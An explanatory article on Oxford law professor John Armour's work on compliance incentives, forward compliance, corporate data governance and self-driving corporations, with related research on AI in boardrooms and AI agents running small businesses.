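# John Armour on AI, self-driving corporations and the future of corporate law

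## John Armour and the use of business law to steer technology

John Armour is Professor of Law and Finance at the University of Oxford and Dean of its Faculty of Law. He works on company law, corporate insolvency and financial regulation, and uses economics to study how legal rules change what managers, lenders and investors do. He studied law at Oxford and Yale and worked at Cambridge before taking his Oxford chair. Saïd Business School's profile page, *John Armour*, lists *The Anatomy of Corporate Law* and *Principles of Financial Regulation* among his books.

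Armour turned to technology later. In a post on Oxford Law Blogs, *Corporate Governance and Technological Risks* (2017), he outlined a project on how smart technology affects the running of companies, and from 2018 he wrote regularly about artificial intelligence (AI). He also led a large study of AI in legal services, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's announcement of his deanship, *John Armour appointed Dean of the Faculty of Law*. His term as dean began on 1 October 2023. He still held the post in July 2026, when a University of Oxford job advertisement, *Professorship of Socio-Legal Studies* (2026), listed him as the contact. He wrote most of his work on AI with co-authors, and the arguments are theirs as much as his.

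### The company and the people outside it

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name. Shareholders put in capital and elect directors, who run the business or hire managers to run it. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. This makes it easy to raise money from strangers. It also means that when a company does more damage than it can pay for, somebody else bears the rest of the loss.

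Managers handle other people's money and may put their own interests first. Economists call the resulting losses, and the cost of preventing them, agency costs. An externality is a cost that a company's activity imposes on people outside it and that the company does not pay, such as a neighbour's crops ruined by factory smoke.

Corporate law deals mainly with agency costs, through directors' duties, shareholder votes and disclosure. Other branches of law deal with externalities. They include regulation, of pollution or consumer credit for instance, and tort law, which lets injured people sue. Most tort claims rest on negligence, so the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless.

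This division of labour supports the standard view of what companies are for. *Directors' Rewards* (Armour, Gordon and Min, 2017) says that managers should maximise the value of the shares within the limits of the law, and that doing so is supposed to serve society as well. It does so only if the other branches of law make companies pay for the harm they do. Most of Armour's writing on technology concerns how those branches fail to do this.

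Armour had already raised this worry in his 2017 outline. Outsiders cannot easily inspect software, so a firm can hide misconduct in it, as Volkswagen did with code that reduced its diesel cars' emissions during tests. Automation also removes employees who might have refused an order or reported it. If managers' pay also follows the share price, Armour reasoned, they are more tempted to cheat, and their victims are unlikely to be shareholders.

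### The 2018 essay on business law

Armour's fullest early statement on the subject is *Putting technology to good use for society* (2018), an essay he wrote with Luca Enriques, Ariel Ezrachi and John Vella, all of Oxford, for the British Academy's programme on the future of the corporation. It examines how corporate, competition and tax law could encourage innovation while containing its dangers.

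The essay's discussion of competition starts from a disagreement between Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that firms with market power innovate more because they keep the rewards, and Kenneth Arrow, who thought that pressure from rivals drives innovation. Later research partly supported both, finding that as firms' markups (the gap between price and cost) rose, innovation first increased and then fell. But Armour and colleagues think the total amount of innovation is the wrong target, because a dominant firm can innovate to make its products incompatible with a rival's, or buy a promising technology and suppress it. They want competition policy to discourage that kind of innovation while leaving the useful kind alone. They offer no test for telling the two apart in advance, which is hard because a change that locks out a rival may also improve the product.

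The tax problem predates the internet, since the international system dates from the 1920s and taxes companies where they produce, do research and hold intellectual property, all of which can move. For example, a group can shift profit by transferring a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and having that subsidiary charge the rest of the group for using it. To prevent this, the law requires the price that independent parties would have agreed, but a unique patent or algorithm may have no such price. Countries then cut their tax rates to attract mobile activities and assets. Customers mostly stay put, so one remedy Armour and colleagues discuss is taxing profits where the customers are. They prefer reforming the whole system to imposing special taxes on digital companies.

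Governments have since made partial progress. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals and on shifting some taxing rights to the countries where customers are. Many countries have enacted the minimum tax, but shifting taxing rights requires a treaty that was still not in force at the start of 2026. Several countries continue to levy the digital taxes that the essay treated as a poor substitute.

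### Emergent social risk

The corporate law part of the essay centers on emergent social risk, a concept that Armour had developed that year. It means a danger to society from a new technology that people did not appreciate until it was in use. The essay's examples include the effect of social media on elections and an algorithm that finds each customer's weak spots and sets prices accordingly. Machine learning makes such surprises more likely because the software derives its rules from large numbers of examples instead of having programmers write them out. Its makers may learn what those rules are only by watching it work.

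Regulators can write rules only against dangers they understand, and they come to understand an emergent risk only after the product is on sale. Until they write a rule, a firm that maximises profit has good reason to keep selling the product, and it breaks no law by doing so.

Although judges can apply negligence law case by case without a rule written in advance, it is almost by definition a poor stopgap for harm that nobody foresaw. A defendant is liable only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. Even after the danger becomes known, much of the harm from digital products is purely financial, and courts rarely award damages for such loss when it results from carelessness.

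Lawmakers could instead make the innovator carry the uncertainty. They could require a licence, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, which the maker must show to be safe before selling them. Or they could impose strict liability, so that the firm pays even for harm it did not foresee. Armour and colleagues argue that under either approach, a firm facing unknown costs may decide not to innovate at all. The EU's product liability law of the time softened strict liability for this reason, by excusing defects that nobody could have discovered. A licensing law also has to define what needs a licence, and the definition goes out of date when technology changes quickly. Strict liability gives an advantage to small firms and subsidiaries, which have little to lose if they face a large claim.

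The authors do not say how much innovation is worth giving up for how much safety. They think nobody can calculate this, because the benefits on one side of the trade-off do not exist yet.

Reputation might fill the gap, since a firm that hurts people can lose business even where the law does not reach. The evidence for this is good but shows a serious limit. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo measured how share prices moved when the UK's financial regulator announced penalties. The price falls were on average nine times the size of the fine, but the reputational loss appeared only where the victims were the firm's own customers or investors. When the harm fell on third parties, the market added nothing to the fine, so reputation gives the least protection to people hurt by an externality. A firm may still suffer in what the essay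 calls its political reputation if bad press leads politicians or officials to act against it, though the essay acknowledges that studies disagree on whether this affects a firm's value.

### Why managers underinvest in compliance

Even a well-drafted rule works only if someone enforces it. Take an invented case. A type of misconduct causes £10m of harm, and regulators catch one offender in ten. A £10m fine then costs the average offender only £1m, and a firm that gains £3m from the misconduct will go ahead. For the expected penalty to equal the harm, the fine has to be the harm divided by the chance of detection:

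£10m ÷ 0.10 = £100m

Firms do face penalties on that scale; BP paid $62bn in fines and clean-up costs after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But a huge fine can bankrupt a firm and put people who did nothing wrong out of work, so governments look for a less harmful way to deter misconduct. The usual answer is a compliance programme, a system inside the firm for training, monitoring and disciplining staff. A firm knows more about its employees than a regulator does. If its programme raises the chance of detection from one in ten to one in two, the fine in the example can fall to £20m. American prosecutors therefore offer lower penalties to firms that have such programmes.

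Those discounts give the company a reason to invest, but managers make the decision, and a large part of their pay is in shares. This is the central point of *Short-Changing Compliance* (Armour, Gordon and Min, 2018), a working paper later published as *Taking Compliance Seriously*. The benefits of compliance arrive over many years because misconduct takes years to come to light. At the American bank Wells Fargo, widespread abuse of customers went on for nearly a decade. But a manager who expects to sell the shares in three years cares about their price at that point.

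That would do no damage if investors valued compliance properly, since a good programme would then raise the share price at once. Armour and his co-authors argue that investors cannot value it because managers prefer to keep quiet about it. They explain this silence as a signalling problem. A firm that announces a programme shows investors that it takes compliance seriously, but also that it thinks it needs to, and the bad news may outweigh the good.

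In an invented example, half the firms in an industry are risky and face expected penalties of £10m each, while the other half are safe and face £1m. A programme costs £2m and cuts expected penalties by 60%, so a risky firm should buy one to save £6m, but a safe firm should not, since it would save only £0.6m. Investors cannot tell the firms apart, so they mark each one down by the average, £5.5m. When a risky firm announces a programme, investors conclude that it is risky and mark it down by £6m instead, which covers the £4m in remaining penalties and the £2m cost. Its shares fall because £6m is more than the £5.5m average, even though the programme makes the firm £4m better off.

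The manager could buy the programme and say nothing, but the cost would then show up in the accounts while the benefit stayed hidden. A manager who plans to sell soon does best by spending less.

Armour and colleagues point out that firms volunteer almost nothing about their compliance work, which is consistent with the signalling account but does not prove it. A company might also stay silent because no one requires it to disclose anything, or because its lawyers fear that a future opponent could use the details in court. Other findings support the broader claim that firms underinvest in compliance. In *Board Compliance* (2020), Armour, Garrett and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of US public companies had a board committee for compliance. *Building Better Compliance*, a commentary on Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin's empirical study of American corporate crime, concludes from their data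 that deterrence appears too weak and that larger fines alone will not fix it.

Boards should correct managers' focus on the short term. But since the mid-1990s, American companies have moved to paying directors, like managers, mostly in shares, to make them more alert to the business. According to *Short-Changing Compliance*, this gave directors the same reason as managers to neglect compliance.

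AI could help here by letting firms monitor their staff more closely and cheaply. Armour and colleagues expect this to reduce agency costs inside firms substantially, but they warn that staff will put their effort into whatever the software measures. The choice of goals for the software then matters more than any single manager's conduct did before, and if the people at the top have bad incentives, better monitoring will spread those incentives further down the firm.

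### Pay, liability and disclosure

The essay proposes several remedies for managers' short horizons and expects them to work best together.

One is to make managers wait longer for their shares. The UK's code for listed companies lengthened the wait from three years to five in 2018, and financial regulators had recently extended the minimum for senior managers at banks and insurers from five years to seven, for at least 40% of their variable pay. The authors admit that the longer the wait, the more the value of the shares depends on what a manager's successor does.

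Another is the clawback, which takes pay back after something has gone wrong. The United States has since tried a version of it on a large scale, through a Securities and Exchange Commission rule of October 2022 that requires listed companies to have a plan for recovering executives' pay if their accounts turn out to be wrong. Early research has not found the compensating pay rises that critics expected. University at Buffalo (2025) reported that firms responded by strengthening their financial reporting, and University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025) reported no rise in chief executives' pay in data from 2019 to 2024. This is encouraging for Armour's proposal, but only indirectly, because the rule concerns misstated accounts and does not cover a bank that mistreats its customers but reports its profits accurately.

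Personal liability would go further. Delaware, the leading American state for company law, requires directors only to make a good-faith attempt at a compliance system. UK directors owe a stricter duty of care, but hardly anyone enforces it while a company is solvent. *Short-Changing Compliance* therefore proposes to make directors liable more readily and to cap what they owe at a proportionate part of their share-based pay, so that they lose in step with shareholders after a failure. Without the cap, directors who feared ruin would spend too much of the shareholders' money on compliance. Public enforcement is another route in British finance. Since 2016, senior bank managers have owed a duty of responsibility that the regulator can enforce.

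Compulsory disclosure addresses the signalling problem most directly. If every firm has to describe its compliance programme, describing one no longer suggests that a firm is risky. Hong Kong has required companies to discuss their compliance with important laws since 2014, and the UK has taken a step in the same direction. According to Archer, which sells risk-management software, UK boards must declare in the annual report for financial years starting in 2026 whether their material internal controls work, including those for compliance, and must explain any gap. How much investors learn from these declarations will depend on how many boards admit to a failure.

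### Forward compliance

These remedies help firms obey existing rules but do not address emergent social risks, which no rule covers yet. Armour proposes forward compliance, under which a firm follows both today's rules and those that regulators are likely to adopt once they know what the firm knows.

The proposal relies on people inside the firm, who are usually the first to see an unexpected harm because they have the data. Suppose data from a shopping app's pricing algorithm show that customers with a nearly empty phone battery accept higher prices. No rule forbids charging them more, and no regulator knows about the pattern. An ordinary compliance team would check the rulebook and find no problem. Under forward compliance, the team asks how the consumer regulator would respond to this information, given the purpose of consumer law. If a ban is likely, the firm stops now, rewrites its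 internal principles of conduct and adjusts bonuses so that nobody earns more by ignoring those principles. Armour and colleagues hope the firm would also tell the regulator, to check its guess.

In *The case for 'forward compliance'*, a short article for the British Academy's magazine, Armour (2018) wrote that the firm should act "as if it were the regulator". He chose that standard over a general appeal to ethics because he questions what would make a company's own ethical policies legitimate. The goals of an existing law at least have public authority, and managers who follow them do not have to work out from scratch what is good for society.

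He also thinks the approach benefits firms. When a scandal breaks, "we broke no laws" is a poor defence, and a firm whose internal emails show people trying to solve the problem will fare better than one whose emails show them burying it. The joint essay adds that regulators cannot punish conduct that was legal at the time, but they may remember it and be harsher on the firm's next offence.

By 2021 Armour was applying similar thinking to the European Commission's proposed rules on AI. In *Aligning Product Regulation and Corporate Governance*, a set of slides for a talk in Paris, Armour (2021) compared two ways of regulating financial products. Officials can set minimum standards, which requires them to understand the risks, or they can require each firm to show from its own data that its product benefits its users. He warned against reducing AI compliance to a "tick-box" list and favoured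 tying it to the second kind of process. Like forward compliance, this draws on what the firm knows, with the further advantage that a supervisor can ask to see the evidence.

Armour and his co-authors concede several limits in their 2018 essay. Forward compliance needs regulators who have clear goals and respond quickly when a firm comes to them, and some fields have weak regulators or none. Firms can also lobby to shape the rules they are meant to anticipate. For these cases, Armour and his co-authors suggest as a backstop that firms should avoid what clearly harms social welfare, including lobbying for shareholders at society's expense. Small firms could not carry out much of an assessment, so the duty would grow with a firm's resources. At the end of the essay, they say they expect large technology companies to become better at steering politics and do not think the outlook for good business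 law is bright.

Armour suggests extending directors' duty of care to cover forward compliance, but this would be hard to enforce. Directors owe that duty to the company, and in practice shareholders are the ones who sue on its behalf. When outsiders bear the harm and shareholders receive the profits, the people with the power to sue are the ones who gained. According to the essay, the duty is also rarely enforced in Britain, and markets do not punish harm to third parties. Forward compliance looks most credible where a public regulator can enforce it, as in British banking, and least credible in a new industry that nobody supervises yet, where emergent risks are most likely to appear.

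Looking for harm also creates legal risk. Once a team has written down that a product may injure people, the injury is foreseeable, and the firm can be liable in negligence if it carries on. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the firm not to look. Armour would presumably reply that the emails come out eventually and that ignorance looks bad too. But that matters little to a manager who will have left by then.

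Published criticism has mostly concerned compliance programmes in general. Haugh, in *The Criminalization of Compliance*, argues that firms build their programmes to avoid prosecution and model them on criminal law, and that such programmes can never fully prevent wrongdoing. Under forward compliance, staff must also consider what a law is for, which answers part of this objection but not all of it. If firms anticipate the regulator mainly because they fear what it will do later, a firm that thinks it can win the argument over the future rule has little reason to comply early.

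## How AI changes the work of company boards

Armour's best-known work on AI is *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), an essay he wrote with Horst Eidenmüller, Professor of Commercial Law at Oxford. The first half is about AI that helps human managers make decisions, and how it affects agency costs and the board. The second half is about hypothetical companies without human directors.

A bank that replaces its loan officers with software no longer risks an officer favouring a friend or approving a bad loan to earn a bonus, so it saves those losses and the cost of supervision. Armour and Eidenmüller expect similar savings throughout firms. But someone at the bank still chose the lending rule, the data behind it and the test it had to pass, and a bad choice now affects every loan. People near the top of the firm make the remaining human decisions, which are fewer but matter more. Armour and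 Eidenmüller accept that total agency costs may only "change shape" rather than fall.

### Data governance

Armour and Eidenmüller use the term "data governance" for a firm's decisions about its data, its AI models, the goals it sets for them and how it uses them. They divide data governance into four parts.

A model can learn only from records that the firm can obtain and lawfully use, and data protection, confidentiality and copyright all limit these. Even lawful data collection can put off staff or customers. The records must also resemble those the model will process in use. Many developers trained software on the emails of Enron, the American energy company, because a regulator had published them, but by 2020 the emails were almost two decades old and full of the American business idiom of their day.

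Another part is choosing and testing models. Suppose a bank wants software to search 10,000 emails for misconduct, and 100 of them contain some. It compares two invented tools:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Emails flagged | 50 | 450 |
| Flagged emails that contain misconduct | 45 | 90 |
| Precision (share of flagged emails that contain misconduct) | 90% | 20% |
| Recall (share of all misconduct that the tool finds) | 45% | 90% |
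| Accuracy (share of all emails sorted correctly) | 99.4% | 96.3% |

Accuracy is a poor guide because a tool that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. Armour and Eidenmüller say that the right measure depends on the use. High precision saves reviewers' time but may let relevant cases through. Tool A misses 55 cases, while Tool B gives staff 360 innocent emails to read. If the misconduct harms outsiders, this seemingly statistical choice can create an externality, because Tool A saves the bank reading time while the outsiders bear much of the harm from the cases it misses.

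The third part is the fit between a model's predictions and the company's goals. A model needs a measurable outcome. Share prices, turnover and short-term risks are easy to measure, while long-term risks, ethical problems and harm to outsiders are not. Armour and Eidenmüller worry that firms will pursue what they can measure, and that this "dashboard myopia" will be worst in companies with several goals. Their worry is a plausible extension of Armour's earlier warning about staff who work to whatever the software monitors. But managers chased quarterly numbers long before machine learning, and the essay has no evidence on how much AI adds to the problem.

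The last part is organisation. A central team has to coordinate the data, but only the business units know where a model would be useful. Employees need training and a reason to use the system, so the firm may have to change how it pays and promotes them.

### The oversight duty

Directors of large companies delegate most decisions, but Delaware law still gives them a duty of oversight. They must see that the company has a working system for detecting problems, and act on its warnings. Chancellor William Allen, a Delaware judge, set out this duty in *Caremark* (1996), a case that followed the prosecution of a health-care company over payments to doctors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors are liable only for failures bad enough to show a lack of good faith, such as having no reporting system at all, and not for honestly setting up a mediocre one.

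*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened directors' duty of oversight. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell had killed three people, and a shareholder sued the directors. Managers had some food-safety procedures, but the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the alleged facts suggested that the board itself had no system for monitoring food safety. Armour and Eidenmüller infer that directors cannot leave oversight to managers, and that boards will increasingly have to show that they have engaged with data governance. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that senior managers owe a duty of oversight too. That duty would presumably cover the executives who choose a company's AI.

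Armour and Eidenmüller think good faith is too weak a standard for judging directors when outsiders are at risk. Judges usually defer to directors because directors know the business better. This makes sense for a decision such as whether to buy or build a model, but less sense for breaches of privacy or copyright, or for the choice of a model's goals, because the people harmed have no say in the company. The authors would therefore withdraw this deference where poor data governance harms people outside the company.

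A stricter standard would face the same obstacle as forward compliance, because the shareholders who would have to enforce it may have profited from the harm. Blue Bell's shareholders did have a reason to sue, since the outbreak also stopped the company's production.

### A committee for data governance

Most American boards have three committees, for nominations, pay and audit. Armour and Eidenmüller see a case for a fourth, on data governance, made up of independent directors recruited for their knowledge of technology. They consider it unsatisfactory to add data governance to the audit committee's already long list of duties.

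The essay's latest figure was from 2013, when 3% of US public company boards had a technology committee. Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, report 17% for the S&P 500, up from 10% in 2018. The S&P 500 contains only large companies, so the rise since 2018 is a better guide to the trend than the gap between 3% and 17%. Most companies have given responsibility for AI to an existing committee, usually audit, although the essay advised against this.

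Smaller companies disclose much less about board oversight of AI. According to the Society for Corporate Governance (2026), the shareholder adviser Glass Lewis found that 54% of S&P 100 companies disclosed some oversight. ISS-Corporate put the share at 22% of the S&P 500 in 2025. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), which covers 3,048 US companies, put it at 8% and found that 16% reported a director with AI skills. Some boards may oversee AI without disclosing it, and the three surveys may not count the same things. None of them measures whether companies with a committee have fewer failures, which is the evidence needed to support the proposal.

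### Algorithms that pursue a stated goal

Human directors can work with vague goals. German law tells the management board of a stock corporation to act in the "best interests of the company", and courts leave it considerable room to decide what that means. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that an algorithm needs a goal function, an exact statement of what it should maximise. Somebody has to decide how much the share price counts and over what period, which other goals matter, how to measure them and what happens when they conflict.

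Mistakes in these decisions are dangerous because an algorithm pursues its goal rigidly, whereas a human manager told to raise the share price is also restrained by conscience and fear of prison. The authors ask whether we would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear power plant mainly to raise the share price in the short term. Such an algorithm might postpone maintenance to save money this year, because an accident within the year would be unlikely. The authors conclude that goal-setting will replace agency problems as the central question of corporate governance. They also doubt that legislators should give algorithms the discretion directors now have, and suggest limiting the goals that such a company may register.

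In *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, Ahern (2026) examines how the duty to act in the company's best interests applies when boards replace employees with AI. She compares four versions of the duty, which range from putting shareholders first to giving weight to everyone with a stake in the company, and finds the duty flexible enough for AI, though people rarely enforce it. Its vagueness lets a board weigh jobs against profits case by case, and the board seldom has to explain the result. Anyone who writes a goal function has to decide in advance how much weight each gets, which is why Armour and Eidenmüller expect a political fight over that decision.

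A company that lets a machine infer its goal from its managers' past decisions, hoping to avoid the fight, may also teach the machine their mistakes. In *AI in Corporate Governance*, Nikolov, Schuerhoff and Wagner (2025) trained a machine on the investment and financing decisions of a large set of firms and worked back to the aims that would explain them. The machine learned from managers to underestimate the shadow cost of capital, which is the full cost of tying up money in the business, including what the money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose that cost is 10% a year and managers act as if it were 7%. A machine trained on their decisions will approve a project that returns 8%, leaving shareholders worse off.

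The bias remained after Nikolov and colleagues allowed for financing difficulties, behavioural factors, and environmental and social aims. Their method for correcting it takes shareholder value as the standard. Somebody still has to choose that standard, so the question that Armour and Eidenmüller raise remains even when a machine is used.

### Whether AI lowers agency costs at the top

Armour and Eidenmüller are inconsistent about agency costs. They say that these costs may only change form overall, but they conclude by predicting that traditional agency problems will become less important. Luca Enriques, who had worked with Armour on the 2018 essay on business law, and Zetzsche give reasons to doubt this prediction in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2019). The fallacy is to compare perfect machines with fallible humans and conclude that technology will make boards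 unnecessary. They think the question to ask is whether the person who selects or controls the software has a conflict of interest.

Their main example is executive pay. In the past, some managers raised their pay by falsifying the dates of their share options. If an algorithm sets pay, managers could instead influence the formula so that correct data produces generous pay, which is harder to detect. The software supplier knows who will choose the product and has reason to please that person. Directors may also be easier to mislead, because they have learned to question a chief executive's account of the business but may trust a report that seems to come from a neutral machine.

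Some of what Enriques and Zetzsche say about the limits of technology is out of date, such as their picture of an algorithm that can only answer yes or no. Their argument about conflicts of interest still holds, because better software is more useful to whoever controls it. That argument barely weakens Armour and Eidenmüller's claim about lower-level employees, whose managers want them monitored. For people at the top of the company, it supports Armour and Eidenmüller's more cautious view that agency costs change form.

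Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, identify a different problem, which can arise even when no one has rigged the software. In their mathematical model, a chief executive sometimes faces a problem he or she cannot solve. The board could help, but asking for help reveals weakness, and a tough board will then dismiss the executive. Shareholders who want the executive to ask must therefore choose a fairly friendly board.

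In one of their examples, converted into pounds, keeping the job is worth £4.8m to the chief executive, and solving the problem earns a bonus of £4m. The board can solve it 60% of the time, so asking the board is worth £2.4m in expected bonus. The executive will ask only if the chance of dismissal is no more than 50%, because at 50% the expected loss from dismissal is also £2.4m.

Now give the executive a private AI adviser that solves 20% of these problems. Asking the board adds only 40 percentage points to the chance of success. The bonus also falls, to about £3.3m, because a safer job lets the company pay less for the same effort. The highest chance of dismissal at which the executive will still ask is now:

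(0.60 − 0.20) × £3.3m ÷ £4.8m ≈ 28%

Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board, which keeps weak executives for longer, and the company loses value. The option of asking the AI changes the bargain even though the executive still takes the problem to the board. AI that makes the executive better at the job also leads to friendlier boards, but the company gains overall. Giving the board its own AI reverses the effect only if it improves the directors' advice much more than it helps the executive. Using AI to find out what the executive is hiding makes no difference in the model, since shareholders have already chosen a board that the executive is willing to confide in.

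Ferreira and Li do not test their theory on data, and they assume that the board gives better advice than the AI. If the AI's advice becomes better, the executive has no reason to ask the board, and having a friendly board no longer yields any information. Their result is still a problem for Armour and Eidenmüller, who expect the board to take on more oversight as AI spreads, because it suggests that AI can make shareholders want a board that monitors less.

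### AI in the boardroom since 2014

In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board, with a vote on investments. Armour and Eidenmüller point out that Vital was legally only an observer. Enriques and Zetzsche suspect that the appointment was a publicity stunt, and say the same may be true of Alicia T, which the Finnish software company Tieto added to the leadership team of one of its units in 2016. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company gave an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer's seat on its board. In 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced a voting seat for an AI system called SKAI.

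Informal use of AI probably matters more. Ahern describes directors who use generative AI to get through long board papers and prepare challenging questions for meetings. Ferreira and Li cite an international survey in which AI adoption among top executives rose by more than half in 2025 and chief executives used AI more often than their colleagues.

Armour and Eidenmüller did not expect AI to be useful for this kind of work so soon. They assumed that business AI would mean supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled, and they reported that about 95% of machine-learning applications worked this way. Such a model needs many similar cases, so it suits frequent, routine questions. They wrote that it could not directly help with rare questions specific to one firm, such as most strategic decisions. The need for data also put small firms at a disadvantage,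 because they had too little to train their own models.

Language models have overturned both premises. Developers have already trained them on enormous amounts of text, so a small company can ask one about a possible merger without having any labelled data. A user can also tell a model in plain words to act in the company's best interests, so an exact goal function is no longer technically necessary. But the model has to interpret that instruction, and how it does so depends partly on training that the board did not choose and may not understand. Models also still need to be tested, and advice on a merger is harder to score than a search for suspicious emails.

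The change also weakens part of the case for a data governance committee. Armour and Eidenmüller thought independent directors could oversee AI well because it would handle generic questions, which an outsider can judge without knowing the company closely. But a director who assesses AI advice on the company's own strategy needs to know the business as well as the technology. The stronger argument for the committee is now the conflict of interest that Enriques and Zetzsche describe, since a chief executive who chooses the AI should not be the only person checking it.

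## Companies with no human directors and who pays for the harm they do

In the second half of *Self-Driving Corporations?*, Armour and Eidenmüller worry mainly about algorithmic failure, in which an algorithm triggers an unlawful act that causes physical or financial harm. The oversight duty does not help, because a company run entirely by an algorithm has no directors to owe it. If the company is a subsidiary, investors in the parent can still complain about the decision to automate it, but a stranger injured by the company has no human manager to hold responsible.

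### Why narrow subsidiaries would come first

Armour and Eidenmüller expect the first self-driving companies to be subsidiaries that large companies set up to run a single activity, as they often do already. In 2020 no software could manage a whole business. But a company with a narrow job faces only a few kinds of decision, and an algorithm that beats people at those could run it profitably even if it is worse than people at everything else. Their examples are a company that holds a pool of loans for investors and a company that owns one self-driving taxi and handles its bookings and bills. Putting the activity in a separate company makes its results easier to see and limits what the owner can lose. They think competition will later push algorithms onto the boards of independent companies too.

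Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, has since let AI agents run real businesses. The narrowest of these, an office vending machine, has gone best. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese digest of a company post, reports that early models gave away stock and turned down good deals, but that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit.

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café in Stockholm. Human baristas did the physical work and received Mona's instructions through a messaging app. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu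 used, and on some days it failed to order bread in time. Within about a month the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, part of it on setup. An Andon Labs employee blamed the agent's limited memory, which made it forget earlier orders.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each devised and ran five online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the design. Each business started on 30 November 2026 with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and the agents had no human help. They could not send unsolicited messages to customers, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a chatbot would not provide on request. All 15 businesses lost money:

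| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent the least. Few new businesses make a profit in 77 hours, so the experiment is better evidence of whether agents can set up a business than of whether they can sustain one. The café also had to pay rent and wages, which are mostly absent when running a vending machine. Even so, the results fit Armour and Eidenmüller's expectation that AI would take on narrow tasks first, although the models are far more general than the software they had in mind.

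### Where the law might allow it

Many legal systems do not require companies to have human directors. Armour and Eidenmüller cite the Cayman Islands as an example. Delaware law is less clear. Section 141(b) of its corporation statute requires board members to be natural persons, but section 141(a) lets a company's charter depart from the rule that a board manages the company. On one reading, a company can therefore do without a board, so the requirement for human members does not apply.

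As a test, LoPucki (2018, *Algorithmic Entities*) registered a Delaware corporation whose charter said that it had no board and that another company would manage it. The state accepted the papers, but that doesn't settle how a judge would rule if somebody challenged the arrangement.

Other types of company may offer an easier way to do without human directors. Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, describe one for the American limited liability company, which its members run largely by private agreement. A founder sets up the company, signs an agreement that it will act as a piece of software decides, transfers the necessary equipment to the company and then withdraws, leaving it with no members. A British company must have at least one human director, but two companies could form a limited liability partnership and agree that the partnership will adopt the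 software's decisions as its own. If both then withdrew, the partnership would probably not last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up and nobody could sign its accounts. Bayern and colleagues take no position on whether any of this is desirable.

Lawmakers could require a human director everywhere. Armour and Eidenmüller think the traditional case for such a rule, which rests on transparency and accountability, is weak, partly because most legal systems already let one company manage a partnership. They add that in an age of self-driving companies the rule would have a new purpose, to ensure that a human is in charge of oversight.

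### A taxi company that cannot pay

Armour and Eidenmüller imagine a taxi group that puts each self-driving taxi into its own company. Suppose that each company has £50,000, and that each year there is a 0.2% chance that its taxi causes £2m of harm. A safety measure costing £1,000 a year would halve that chance. (Most countries already require some motor insurance. The example leaves it out, to stand for any business that can do more damage than it can pay for.)

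| Expected yearly amount | Without the measure | With the measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to other people | £4,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Payments by the company | £100 | £50 | £50 |

Society benefits from the measure, which costs £1,000 and prevents £2,000 of harm. But the company will not buy it, because the company can never lose more than its £50,000 and so would save only £50. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay the damages a court awards.

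Splitting the fleet into separate companies creates much of the problem. A fleet of 1,000 taxis can be expected to cause two accidents and £4m of harm a year. A single company with all £50m of the fleet's assets could pay for both accidents. If each taxi belonged to a separate company with £50,000 of assets, the two companies liable would pay £100,000 between them, leaving the victims to bear £3.9m.

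Taxi owners were using separate companies to limit their liability long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man run over by a New York taxi sued an owner who had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable. Armour and Eidenmüller accept that the problem is old, but say that automation could make it much worse. Managers of an ordinary company may be personally liable if they take reckless risks, but a self-driving company has no such managers.

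*Walkovszky* also helps to explain why the authors do not rely on "piercing the corporate veil", the doctrine that lets courts make shareholders pay a company's debts. Courts use it against abuse of the corporate form, and most algorithmic failures will involve no such abuse.

They also reject a high minimum capital requirement. To cover the accident in the example, each taxi company would have to hold £2m, so a fleet of 1,000 would tie up £2bn to pay for two accidents a year. Only very rich firms could enter the market. A lower requirement would be cheaper, but a company in trouble may already have lost the money by the time a victim sues.

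### Permitted goals and strict liability

The authors' first proposal builds on their argument about goal functions. Legislators would define a range of permitted goals, and the founders of a self-driving company would declare at registration that its algorithm stays within that range. If the company later went outside it, the authorities would have to wind the company up and remove it from the register.

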